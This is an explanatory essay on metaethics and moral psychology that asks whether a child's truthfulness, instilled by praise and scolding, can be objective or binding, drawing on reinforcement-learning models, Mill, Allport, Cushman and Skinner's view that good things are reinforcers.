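# Can values formed by reinforcement alone be objective?

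## What it means for a value to be objective, universal or binding

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are about, whether any are true, and how anyone could find out. One of its disputes is about values that people acquire through training. In reinforcement, the consequences of a behaviour make it more likely in future, and on some accounts this process explains everything a person cares about. If those accounts are right, it is unclear whether any of a person's values could be correct or give them a real reason to act.

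Suppose a child's parents praise her when she tells the truth and scold her when she lies. After some years, she tells the truth even when nobody could find out if she lied. She also thinks lying is wrong, judges other people accordingly, and minds when she lies herself. Truthfulness is then one of her values and more than a habit, because she cares about it for its own sake and uses it to judge actions.

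A child may think lying is wrong because her parents approved of honesty, but their approval seems unlikely to be what makes her belief true, since they might have approved of something else. What makes it true might be a fact about lying that holds whatever anyone thinks of it, a fact about people who have to rely on one another's word, or a fact about what this particular child cares about most. Noncognitivists reject the question, because they hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* cites A. J. Ayer, for whom "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. If Ayer is right, the child is expressing disapproval and there is nothing for her to be right about. Everyone else has to explain what kind of fact would make her right.

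### Two senses of "objective"

Philosophers usually use "objective" in a strong sense, to mean stance-independent. A stance-independent fact is true whatever anyone believes, feels or wants about the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. The fact that it is carbon is stance-independent, because if we all believed otherwise, we would all be wrong. But if we all came to think the diamond was worth more than $1,000, it would be worth more.

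According to Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence*, a fact is stance-independent, roughly, if a full account of what makes it the case can leave out everyone's attitudes, including those they would have in other circumstances. The wrongness of lying would fail this test if lying were wrong because a perfectly informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. No such observer exists, and no living person's opinion could change whether lying is wrong, but its wrongness would still depend on a hypothetical attitude.

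A value can be objective and still depend on minds in some ways. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker intends, and part of the harm of lying lies in how people feel when they discover it. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, an essay on the different things people mean by moral words, considers an extreme case of training in which the Nazis won the war and brainwashed everybody into thinking that torturing Jews was moral. The essay points out that torturing Jews would still not raise the average well-being of conscious creatures. Facts about well-being depend on minds, but they do not change when opinions about morality change. The example leaves open whether wrongness consists in such facts. The essay stipulates that it does, using a definition from the neuroscientist Sam Harris, and someone who doubts the definition has no reason to be persuaded by the example.

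A value can also be weakly objective, meaning that there is a fact of the matter its holder can be mistaken about, even if that fact depends partly on what the holder is like. The diamond's price is like this for any single buyer. It depends on what people in general think, but she can still get it badly wrong.

*Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017), which builds on the work of the philosopher Sharon Street, gives an example of how a value judgement can be mistaken. Laura thinks she has good reason to order the bluefin tuna. According to Hopster, whether she is right depends on all her own judgements about what she has reason to do, together with the ordinary facts. She could be mistaken in several ways. She may not know that the species is endangered, although she would care if she did. She may know this and object to eating endangered animals, but fail to connect the two when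 the waiter arrives. Or she may never have thought to question the choice because her parents regularly ordered tuna. In each case she is mistaken by her own standards, even before she notices. She can find out what she really has reason to do by asking what she would judge if she were fully coherent, imaginative and informed.

The truthful child can make the same sort of mistake. Suppose she believes that every lie is wrong, including a lie to a violent man who wants to know where her friend is hiding. If her concern for her friend would outweigh her objection to lying once she thought it through, her training has left her with a false belief about what she has reason to do. This is an error even if there is no stance-independent fact about whether lying is wrong.

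### Three senses of "universal"

People often confuse objectivity with universality. The word "universal" adds to the confusion because it can mean that a value applies to everyone, that everyone accepts it, or that an argument for it could persuade everyone.

Strictly, a universal value is one that holds for every agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism* gives two cases which show that a value can be objective without being universal, or universal without being stance-independent. In the first, John is tall for a man but short for a professional basketball player. His tallness is relative to a comparison group, but thinking does not make him tall. In the second, "good" means "approved of by Caesar". What is good would then be the same for every speaker, but it would depend entirely on what one man approved of.

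Universal acceptance of a value does not show that the value is correct. If every parent on earth praised honesty and punished lies, with complete success, every adult would agree that lying is wrong. We could learn a good deal about parents from that agreement, but not whether the adults were right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* observes, accepting a principle is far from showing that it is true, and the principles thin enough for nearly everyone to accept, such as "murder is wrong", settle very little because people still disagree about which killings are murder. A claim can also be true without being widely accepted. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but it goes straight.

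Even researchers have trouble keeping these notions apart. Psychologists who want to know whether ordinary people think morality is objective typically describe a disagreement and ask whether at least one party must be mistaken. Hopster reports a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues in which people treated the acceptability of first-trimester abortion as objective in only 15% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. But a person who answers that both parties may be right could still think that moral truth is a matter of fact that varies between groups, as tallness does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many such studies seem to measure belief in a single standard for everyone rather than belief in an objective one.

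Lying could perhaps be objectively wrong even if no argument would persuade every liar. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* claims that no argument can persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event in it. Suppose some component puts out +3 volts at the moment of acceptance. An engineer could then build an almost identical mind with a device inside that turns the +3 into −3, and that mind would reject the same argument.

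A follow-up essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, extends the point beyond ethics. There could be minds that refuse to infer B from "A" and "if A then B", and minds that expect an event to be less likely the more often it has happened before. No proof or experiment would move them, yet nobody concludes that the age of the Earth is a matter of opinion. A reader commenting under the follow-up objected that people who worry about this are thinking only of sufficiently sane and intelligent minds, which might all come to accept quantum mechanics and still disagree about justice. This is a good objection, and it does show a difference between ethics and physics, but it is less clear what it threatens. A clever liar might agree with every claim the child makes about lying and remain unmoved. He would then lack a motive to be honest, but whether he also lacks a reason is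 a further question.

### What it is for a value to be binding

A value is binding on an agent if it gives that agent a real reason to comply, whether or not the agent is inclined to. Objectivity does not guarantee this. For example, it is an objective fact that diamond is carbon, but that fact alone gives nobody a reason to act. Moral claims seem to differ from claims about carbon or colour in this respect, because if something is morally good, everyone seems to have at least some reason to promote or protect it.

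A rule can apply to someone without being binding on them. Chess gives players a reason to castle early, and etiquette gives visitors a reason to follow local customs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* notes that such reasons may have no genuine claim on us, unlike the reason to be loyal to a friend. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued for this point in a 1972 paper, which Hauptli (2013) explains in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*. One rule of etiquette requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies to a guest whatever he wants, even if he thinks it is nonsense, but he may still be right that he has no reason to follow it.

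Immanuel Kant held that some moral demands follow from what it is to be a rational agent, and so bind every such agent. Foot thought that morality had no better claim than etiquette to bind people regardless of their aims, and that it seems to have one because we teach it more stringently. She suggested that a person can feel that she has to do the moral thing without there being any special sense in which she has to, just as she can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving downwards. The truthful child fits this description, since her conviction that she *must* own up may come from how sternly her parents spoke. Foot did not think that giving up Kant's claim would ruin morality, because people can care about justice or about other people's suffering without believing that reason compels them to.

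A reason can also bind one person and not another. In Hopster's example, the fact that a song is by Prince gives Johnny a reason to turn up the volume but gives Jackie none. A more troubling example comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon proposes that justice is a set of rules people agree on because each gains from the others' restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, anyone who could break the rules undetected and keep the benefits would have no reason to obey them. The child who tells the truth unwatched is in that position, so if Glaucon is right, she has no reason to obey the rule she is keeping.

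Weak objectivity has a problem here too. Philosophers imagine a perfectly coherent and well-informed Caligula who enjoys torturing people and whose other values all support it. On Hopster's account, what he has reason to do depends on his own standpoint, so he makes no mistake. Other people may have excellent reasons to stop him, but most of us want to say that he also has a reason to stop himself, and weak objectivity alone does not imply that he does.

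### The sceptical argument

With these definitions in place, the case against the truthful child is short.

1. Her value came wholly from reinforcement.
2. Reinforcement would have instilled the opposite value just as readily, had her parents praised successful lies and scolded her for honesty.
3. So her value answers to nothing beyond the training.
4. So it is neither objective nor binding.

Those who doubt that reward and punishment alone could produce a value deny step 1. Those who think that reinforcement can track what is good for someone deny step 2, since a child who lies will tend to lose her friends whatever her parents praise. Others grant that the training could have gone either way but deny step 3, because they think training can create a standard that the trained person may then fail to meet. Behaviourists who identify good things with reinforcers (consequences that make the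 behaviour before them more likely) can accept steps 1 to 3 but deny that the value loses its objectivity in step 4, because what reinforces a person is a matter of fact. Error theorists, who hold that moral judgements claim an objective authority that nothing has, accept the conclusion.

Philosophers who think a value's authority depends on whether we endorse it on reflection reject the claim in step 4 that the value cannot bind, because the child might learn exactly how she came by it and still endorse it. Others defend relational value, which consists in a relation between a thing and a kind of agent, as being nutritious does. They reject any inference in step 4 from "holds only for some" to "not objective". And if "good" refers to whatever our actual training taught us to value, step 3 fails even though step 2 is true, because honesty would still have been good if the training had gone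 the other way, though we might not have called it "good".

### The genetic fallacy

A common first reaction to the sceptic is that their argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of rejecting smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. This would be silly, since overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have found that evidence without the Nazis.

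Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, examines what an argument from origins needs in order to succeed. A belief produced by a reliable process is probably true, but an unreliable origin does not make a belief probably false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no evidence that the belief is false. The critic would need to show that the belief came from an *anti-reliable* process, one that produces falsehoods much more often than truths. Step 2 prevents the sceptic about the truthful child from showing this, because it describes reinforcement as instilling a value as readily as its opposite.

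The argument as it stands does not show that the child is wrong about lying, because the phrase "answers to nothing beyond the training" in step 3 has two possible meanings. It can mean that nothing beyond the training explains why she has the value, which is roughly what steps 1 and 2 support. It can also mean that nothing beyond the training could make the value correct, which is what step 4 requires. The second claim does not follow from the first without a further premise.

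The sceptic should not be dismissed yet, however, because the causes of a belief do bear on whether to trust it. *The Genetic Fallacy*, which is wary of the label, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We cannot check its search ourselves, so we trust its moves because we understand how it searches for them. If the child learns that her parents' praise would have convinced her of anything, her conviction is no longer much evidence that lying is wrong, and she has to look for other grounds. For smoking, she can easily find them in the medical evidence. For lying, she may say that lies hurt people and destroy trust, and the sceptic will ask who taught her to mind about that. To get from a worrying origin to the conclusion in step 4, the sceptic has to show either that every ground she could offer came from the same training and is no more reliable, in which case she loses her justification,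 or that there was never anything for such a value to be right about.

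## How reinforcement produces values, and whether it can do so alone

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that the truthful child's value came wholly from reinforcement. Psychologists have quite exact theories of how reward and punishment change behaviour, and these theories explain much of how a child could come to value honesty. It is less clear that reinforcement alone could produce that value.

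### Learning from consequences

In operant conditioning, an animal or person learns from the consequences of what they do. A hungry rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press the lever more often. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist who later identified good things with reinforcers, studied this kind of learning in rats and pigeons.

Food is a primary reinforcer because it works on a hungry rat without any learning. Praise is at least partly a conditioned reinforcer. "Well done" means nothing to a newborn, but the words come with hugs and treats so often that an older child will work for the words alone. These effects can fade when the reinforcement stops, which psychologists call extinction. A rat presses a lever less and less once the lever stops delivering food, and a child will probably care less about praise if it never again comes with anything she likes.

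The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule for how such learning proceeds:

change in V = a(L − V)

Here V is how much reward the child expects when she tells the truth, L is the reward she actually gets, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast she learns. The difference L − V is the prediction error, or how far the reward exceeds her expectation. Suppose she expects nothing at first, each honest answer earns praise worth 1, and a is 0.3. After the first honest answer, V rises from 0 to 0.3. The second time, the praise surprises her less, so V rises by only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, to 0.51. After the third, it is 0.657. If her parents then stop praising her, L drops to 0 and V shrinks by 30% with each honest answer, to 0.460 and then 0.322.

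Cushman (2013), a psychologist who applies these theories to moral judgement, points out that a learner of this sort keeps a running average of past rewards without remembering each one. If praise worth 1 arrives half the time, V will hover around 0.5. When several things could predict a reward, V is the total expectation from all of them, so the rule also affects which of them gets credit. Suppose the child's father praises her whatever she says. His presence already predicts the praise, so there is no prediction error when she tells him the truth, and his praise doesn't reinforce her honesty.

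The Rescorla-Wagner rule has a limitation that matters for moral learning. According to Cushman, it cannot attach value to an action, or pass value back from a reward to the steps that led up to it. Yet rewards for honesty often come late. The child owns up to breaking a vase, sees her mother's face soften, and only then hears the praise. Temporal-difference learning deals with such sequences by using a different error:

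error = r + gV(next) − V(now)

In this formula, r is the reward at the current step, V(now) is the value of that step, and V(next) is the value of the step it leads to. The number g, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner multiplies the error by a and adds the result to V(now). Because of the term gV(next), reaching a step that usually comes before a reward counts as a small reward in itself.

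Suppose g is 0.9 and a is still 0.3. The first time the child owns up, the immediate result is a softened face, which has no value for her yet, so the value of owning up doesn't change. The praise that follows then raises the value of the softened face to 0.3. The second time, owning up leads to a face worth 0.3, so the error is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the value of owning up rises by 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.081 before the praise arrives.

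| Occasion | Value of the softened face | Value of owning up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Something similar seems to happen in the brain. Cushman describes experiments in which researchers showed monkeys a visual cue and then gave them juice. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice came. Once the cue reliably predicted the juice, the neurons stopped responding to the juice and fired when the cue appeared. Most of these experiments did not require the subject to do anything, but others found similar learning signals for actions. Researchers have also found such signals in people who receive social rewards, including approval for giving to charity, so it is reasonable to think that praise can teach children in a similar way.

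### When a means becomes an end

A child for whom owning up has a value of 0.9 will tend to own up, but truthfulness is one of her values only if she also cares about it for its own sake. John Stuart Mill explained in *Utilitarianism* (1863) how people could come to care about something in this way.

Mill's example is money. He says it is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. But because people associate money with the things it buys, many come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and may keep growing while their desire for those things fades.

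He thought that the love of virtue begins in the same way. At first, people want to be virtuous only because virtue brings them pleasure and, especially, protects them from pain. Through this association they can come to want virtue as a good in itself, and then take pleasure in the virtue they have and feel pain at not having more. This fits the truthful child well, who minds lying even when no one scolds her.

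Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, and he tried to reconcile this with the love of virtue by saying that virtue becomes part of a person's happiness. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore objects that Mill's admissions about money and virtue are in "naked and glaring contradiction" with his argument that pleasure alone is desirable because people desire nothing else. Moore may well be right, but his objection does not undermine Mill's account of how we come to love virtue, because people could acquire a love of money or honesty by association even if neither is part of their happiness.

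Mill also distinguished desire from will. People with fixed purposes, he said, carry them out without thinking of any pleasure, and may continue after the pleasure has gone. He attributed this to habit, and added that the fact that something results from habit is no reason to presume it good in itself. A child who told the truth as automatically as some people lock the front door would have a habit of honesty, and perhaps nothing more. The learning rules explain such a habit quite easily, but a child's shame at lying and her low opinion of other liars need more explanation.

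### Values that outlast their rewards

Under the learning rules, extinction looks like a serious problem for the claim that reinforcement explains everything. The child tells the truth even when nobody could find out whether she had lied, so nobody praises her for it. With a at 0.3, ten unrewarded honest acts would lower V from 0.657 to under 0.02. She should soon stop telling the truth, but she goes on for years.

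Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, concluded that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then function independently of them, so that the remaining connection is "historical, not functional". In one of his examples, a sailor may have learned to love the sea while earning a living on it, but he still longs for it after he has become a wealthy banker. In another, a good workman does careful work even when neither his security nor anyone's praise depends on it, and even when it costs him money. By contrast, a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell will stop if food never follows.

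Behaviourists answered that old surroundings can set off old behaviour, so an angler who used to fish on sunny days may feel like fishing when the sun comes out in the city. Allport replied that this leaves people's interests too much to chance, and that people pick out things that suit the interests they already have.

He gave more attention to an objection from the psychologist William McDougall, who asked why skills like walking and dressing do not become passions once we have practised them enough. Allport answered that a skill drives us only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake and an adult does not, but art, science and love are never complete. This plausibly explains the workman, who can always do a better job. It seems less plausible for the truthful child, who may find honesty easy by now and still be ashamed of a lie.

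Someone who thinks reinforcement explains the child's honesty has better replies than the one about the angler. The child may be getting other rewards, such as her friends' trust. She may also have stopped getting the evidence that would change her mind. On the simplest version of these theories, a learner revises the value of an act only when she does it. Suppose scolding has given lying a value of −0.657. If she then never lies, she never finds out that nobody would scold her any more, and the value stays at −0.657. This could explain much of adult morality, though probably not all of it. Cushman reports that people also learn from the rewards they would have got by choosing differently, so the child's aversion might weaken if she saw a friend lie and get away with it.

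Another possibility is that she rewards herself. If she is proud of an honest act that nobody saw, her pride rewards the act, so extinction need never begin. But she is proud because she already values honesty, so her pride can help explain why the value lasts, though not how she acquired it.

None of this refutes step 1 of the sceptical argument, which is about where the child's value came from. Allport himself traced adult motives back to the needs of infancy. But if he is right, the child is not still secretly after the praise.

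### Model-free and model-based learning

Allport also mentioned rats that learned a behavior because they were hungry and kept doing it after they were full. Psychologists now use a similar experiment to distinguish two kinds of reinforcement learning. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it away from the lever until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again.

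A *model-free* learner would do this. It stores a value for each act in each situation and chooses the act with the highest value, but it keeps no record of what the act leads to. Pressing the lever has a high value because of past rewards, and eating a large meal does not immediately change that. A *model-based* learner keeps a record of what leads to what and chooses acts by predicting their outcomes. It would stop pressing, because it would predict food and the rat does not want any. As Cushman notes, rats do sometimes stop, so they seem capable of both. Allport took his rats as evidence that a motive can outlive its origin in reward, but on the model-free account, reward explains why they carry on, at least for a while.

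Cushman (2013) and Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) both use this distinction to explain moral judgement. Someone might think that she must tell George the truth because lying is wrong, or because deceiving him would eventually hurt him. Cushman suggests that the first thought draws on a value attached to the act, and the second on a prediction about its outcome. Ayars (2016) similarly describes the resulting conflict as one between the value people place on an outcome and the disvalue they place on an action.

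Cushman and Crockett's main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Most people think it acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, but few think it acceptable to push someone in front of it. Cushman argues that people judge the two acts differently because pushing others has usually gone badly since childhood, while flipping switches has not. Crockett adds that children learn from their victims' distress and their parents' warnings as well as from their own punishments. They may also change the value they give an act by imagining its consequences.

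The truthful child who refuses to lie to a violent man about where her friend is hiding might be making the same kind of judgement. Years of scolding could have given lying a negative value that stays the same even when the outcome of lying changes.

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested whether people are averse to harmful acts even when they know nobody will get hurt. Some of the 108 participants carried out five pretend attacks, such as using a hammer to hit a plastic pipe inside a research assistant's trouser leg, firing a replica handgun in his face, and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Others watched someone else do these things. The rest did harmless things with similar movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured how much the resistance in each person's blood vessels rose above its resting level, since vessels tend to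 constrict under stress.

Just before the act, resistance had risen by an average of 75 in people about to perform a pretend attack, 34 in those about to watch one, and 29 in those about to do something harmless. Afterwards the averages were 47, 10 and −28. If people had only been imagining a victim's pain, watching should have affected them as much as acting did. Cushman and colleagues concluded that part of the aversion is to the act itself.

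These results call for some caution because the researchers had to leave 33 people out of the physiological analysis, individual scores varied widely, and those who performed the attacks did not report feeling worse than those who watched. A more important limitation for the question of where values come from is that nobody measured the participants' histories of reward and punishment. Cushman and colleagues favour the psychologist James Blair's proposal that hitting becomes unpleasant to us because it so often comes with crying. Their results fit this proposal, but would also fit an inborn aversion to hitting people.

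An aversion to an act also differs from a belief that it is wrong. People learn to dislike touching hot pans without condemning cooks who touch them. Cushman does report some evidence that the two are connected. In one set of studies, people who said they would be more upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife were also more likely to condemn harmful acts in moral dilemmas, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. But this is a correlation, and something else about these people might explain both answers.

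More recent work has tried to change people's moral decisions by controlling the consequences. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, ran four experiments with 2,328 people in total. Each participant faced a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule recommended one choice and weighing costs and benefits recommended the other, and saw what happened after each decision. Following the rule always turned out well for one group and always badly for the other. In the first experiment, the share of cost-benefit choices in the group where rules turned out badly rose from 51.8% at the start to 68.2% by the thirteenth and last dilemma. In the group where rules turned out well, it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%.

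This is good evidence that different histories of consequences can lead people to different moral choices, which defenders of the reinforcement account needed. It also partly corrects Cushman and Crockett's account. When Maier and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices, they found that most participants were learning in a model-based way, by estimating how likely each kind of choice was to turn out well. The researchers used people's feelings about imaginary harmless acts, such as shooting a prop gun, to test for model-free learning, and the training had no detectable effect on those feelings.

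However, people learn from far more than thirteen dilemmas in childhood, and model-free values may take longer to change. Other evidence suggests that model-free learning matters in moral life. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) found that people rely on it more when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves.

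### Whether reinforcement works alone

Learning rules describe what happens once something is rewarding, but do not explain why anything is rewarding. If a child had never liked food, warmth or company, her parents would have had nothing to train her with. Evolution supplied these likings, so reinforcement could not have produced her values by itself.

Children probably inherit more than hunger and a liking for hugs. Blair argues that other people's crying and fear are unpleasant to us without any training, and that we learn to dislike hitting, insults and deceit because they cause such distress. Psychopaths respond less to distress, which might explain why an ordinary upbringing fails to give them ordinary values. But Cushman notes that they are also worse at learning to avoid unpleasant outcomes in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their values comes from their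 weaker response to distress.

Some moral aversions may owe little to reinforcement. Crockett thinks that part of our reluctance to act in moral dilemmas comes from a fixed, reflex-like tendency to hold back when we expect something bad. Cushman accepts that his account covers only some moral norms. He cites evidence that the aversion to incest between siblings depends partly on an evolved mechanism for recognising relatives, which takes growing up together as a sign of kinship.

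The philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail goes further, arguing that people have an innate, universal moral grammar comparable to the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language. One of his reasons is that people draw moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. For example, they judge it worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of doing so.

Cushman thinks reinforcement could explain the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Plans that include the step "harm a person" have usually led to tears or a scolding, while those that include the step "divert a train" have not. Even if he is right, a child could learn this only if she could already tell which parts of a plan are means and which are side effects. Crockett accepts something like Mikhail's account of how we analyse actions, but objects that it does not explain how we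 come to attach values to them. Perhaps much of the analysis is innate and most of the values are learned.

The same issue comes up for lying. When a mother scolds her child for lying, the child has just said something false, but she has also spoken quickly while standing in the kitchen. To learn not to lie, rather than not to speak quickly in kitchens, she has to see what her lies have in common, which requires some idea of what she believed and what she wanted her mother to believe. Scolding may draw her attention to what they have in common, but it cannot teach her not to lie if she is unable to recognise it.

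The philosopher Shaun Nichols emphasises inference instead, arguing that children can work out moral rules rationally from the evidence they get. Suppose a child is considering two rules. One forbids saying false things. The other forbids letting people believe false things, so it also covers keeping quiet. Half of the ways of breaking the broader rule involve no false statement, so if her parents enforced it and scolded every kind of breach equally often, the chance that five scoldings in a row would all follow false statements would be only 1 in 32. Under the narrower rule, all five would have to, which makes the pattern 32 times as likely. If she sees this pattern, she can reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is allowed, unless she had strong reasons to expect the broader rule.

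On this account, she learns from the scoldings because they are evidence, and she could have learned as much by watching her brother get scolded. Whether this still counts as reinforcement depends on how broadly we use the word, since model-based learners also infer which actions lead to which outcomes. But she can only learn which rule her parents enforce from this kind of inference. She also has to care about following the rule, and reward and punishment may still best explain why she does.

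In Maier and colleagues' theory, the reward that people learn from is their own judgement of how right or wrong their decision was. Participants in their experiments therefore needed some moral standards before they could learn from the outcomes. Many of these standards may have come from a chain of earlier reinforcement, but that chain starts with likes and dislikes that the child was born with.

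Step 1 is therefore too strong. A more defensible premise is that the child came to value honesty because reinforcement acted on her inborn likes and dislikes and on a mind that can classify actions and infer rules. The sceptic may accept this change, because they can raise the same doubts about what evolution gave her as about what her parents did. But it makes step 2 harder to defend, because step 2 says that reinforcement would have instilled the opposite value just as readily. Her parents could perhaps have taught her to enjoy harmless fibs, but if she was born disliking other people's distress, they would have had much more trouble teaching her to enjoy lies that make her friends cry.

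## The behaviourist claim that good things are reinforcers

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that reinforcement caused the truthful child's value, and raises the question of whether anything could make that value correct. Skinner thought a science of reinforcement could answer this question too, because in his view to be good is to be reinforcing. He wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that "Good things are positive reinforcers," a line that the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 6* (2021) quotes.

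Positive reinforcers are rewards such as food and praise. On Skinner's account, bad things are negative reinforcers, which make a behaviour more likely when it removes or avoids them. If a child learns to own up quickly because this ends her father's angry silence, the silence is a negative reinforcer. Punishment, by contrast, makes a behaviour less likely, as when a scolding leads her to lie less. Strictly speaking, the good things about the child's honesty are the praise and trust that follow it, though being honest may also become a conditioned reinforcer in its own right, as money does.

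### "Ought" as a prediction

Many people think that science can tell us how to get a result but not which results we should want. Skinner rejected this division in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), in a chapter that the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Culture and Control* (2014) reproduces. He claimed that a sentence with "ought" in it is often a prediction about reinforcement. On his analysis, "You ought to take an umbrella" makes at least three claims:

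1. Staying dry reinforces you.
2. An umbrella will keep you dry if it rains.
3. It will rain.

Skinner translated moral advice into claims about reinforcement that scientists can test. On his reading, "You ought to love your neighbour" means that other people's approval reinforces you and that your group approves of people who love their neighbours. If a child's parents tell her that she ought to be honest, they may similarly mean that approval reinforces her and that honesty will earn it.

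Skinner recognised that people also say "ought" simply to get others to do things. He called this use a concealed command, and thought people mostly use the word this way when they tell one another to love their neighbours. Commands are neither true nor false, so this part of his account resembles Ayer's.

The predictive translation has a problem when nobody could find out whether the child had lied, because then nobody will approve of her honesty. Unless something else reinforces it, such as her own pride, the prediction is false, and so, according to the translation, it is false that she ought to be honest on that occasion. Glaucon's account of justice had the same result for anyone who could break the rules undetected.

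### The survival of a culture

Skinner also wanted to evaluate the practices of whole groups. Ruiz and Roche explain in *Values and the Scientific Culture of Behavior Analysis* that he divided values into three kinds. The first is things that are good for a person because of that person's biology, such as food. The second is the good of others, which a person promotes because other people reinforce helpful behaviour. The third is the good of the culture, which a person may promote because the culture has ways of inducing its members to work for its survival.

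Honesty could involve all three. A child who is praised for honesty enjoys the treats that come with the praise. Her parents praise her partly because they don't want to be deceived, and Skinner gives this as a reason why a group "ought" to approve of honesty. A group whose members trust one another may also outlast its rivals.

Skinner compared this last effect with natural selection. Genetic traits spread if they help organisms survive and reproduce, behaviours become more common if they lead to reinforcers, and practices persist if they help the groups that follow them. According to Ruiz and Roche, by 1956 he was calling survival the "ultimate criterion" for judging a culture.

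He acknowledged that a practice that helps a group in one period may harm it in another. He also accepted that a culture's existence now does not show that it is better than those that have died out, since they may have faced stiffer competition. Worse, he granted, a group may be more likely to survive if its members are unhappy, or may survive only if many of them submit to slavery.

Skinner did not think that anyone had to choose survival as a value. A man jumps out of the way of a car because of his past experience and because his ancestors jumped away from danger, not because he has first decided that life is better than death. In the same way, Skinner said, a long biological and cultural history leads some people to propose changes that help their culture last. He was willing to say that such a person uses survival as a criterion, but only "if the expression will not be misunderstood".

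He was just as blunt in 1971. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 7* (2021) quotes his answer to someone who asks why they should care whether a particular kind of economic system survives. He says there is no good reason, but if their culture has not convinced them that there is, "so much the worse for your culture". It is hard to tell from these remarks whether he treats survival as a standard for judging cultures or only as the explanation of why some still exist.

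### Facts about value, or nothing but reinforcement

Skinner's theory can seem to support the view that values are objective. Whether praise makes a child more honest is a factual question, which her parents can answer by watching her. Skinner also says that what someone feels about a fact "is a fact also", in a line quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Skinner's Quote of the Day* (2021).

The child can also be wrong about what is good for her. She might expect a trophy to matter enormously, but practise no more after winning it than before. Goodness is therefore at least weakly objective on this theory. It may even pass Cuneo's test for stance-independence. If Skinner was right that psychologists could explain behaviour without mentioning thoughts or feelings, they could also explain why something is good without mentioning them.

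But if the child's parents had praised successful lies, lying would have had reinforcing consequences, and honesty might not have. Only the effects on other people and on the culture could make that upbringing a mistake, and those are also matters of reinforcement and survival. Skinner wrote in 1956 that "any list of values is a list of reinforcers". In his earlier book he said that where science cannot decide between two courses of action, the choice is a guess rather than a value judgement. Someone who wanted to know whether honesty *deserved* the praise may conclude that values are nothing more than reinforcement.

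An optimist will say that Skinner discovered what goodness is, while a nihilist will say that he could not find it and so gave its name to something else. No experiment could settle which of them is right.

### Species-wide values

The philosopher William Rottschaefer (1982), one of the optimists, argues in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory* that Skinner's science can discover some values that all humans share and that do not depend on what any person or society believes, wants or chooses. Skinner commented on a draft and told Rottschaefer in a letter that he would rather say that ethics has its basis in psychology than that the two are identical, but his only reason was unease about how philosophers work.

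Rottschaefer first separates reinforcers from pleasures. Whether something reinforces a behaviour depends on its effect on that behaviour, and feelings are at most a clue to this. In examples he takes from Skinner, nutritious food is reinforcing because it keeps the body working, not because it tastes good, and sex is valuable because the species needs it to survive.

He then points out that "good" is a relational predicate. Food is good in relation to a hungry person because of its effects on them, not because it has a physical property of goodness. It stops being reinforcing once they are full. Rottschaefer thinks this kind of relativity is harmless, because whether food is reinforcing doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

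Rottschaefer's (1995) most important claim is that all humans share some reinforcers. In *B.F. Skinner and the Grand Inquisitor*, he says that spinach may reinforce one person and not another, and that football reinforces North Americans more than soccer does, while the reverse is true in South America. But he thinks food, shelter, friends, family and learning reinforce people in every culture and period. Evolution explains many of these reinforcers, since people who sought food and shelter were more likely to survive and have children.

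Skinner himself seems to have disagreed. Ruiz and Roche quote him as saying that "what is good in one culture may not be good in another", and he called his position cultural relativism. Rottschaefer can accept most of this. In *The Limitations of Ethical Theory*, he lists health, fulfilling work and justice as values of the species, which he says are general enough to take different forms in different groups, just as two cultures could agree that food is good but disagree about what to eat.

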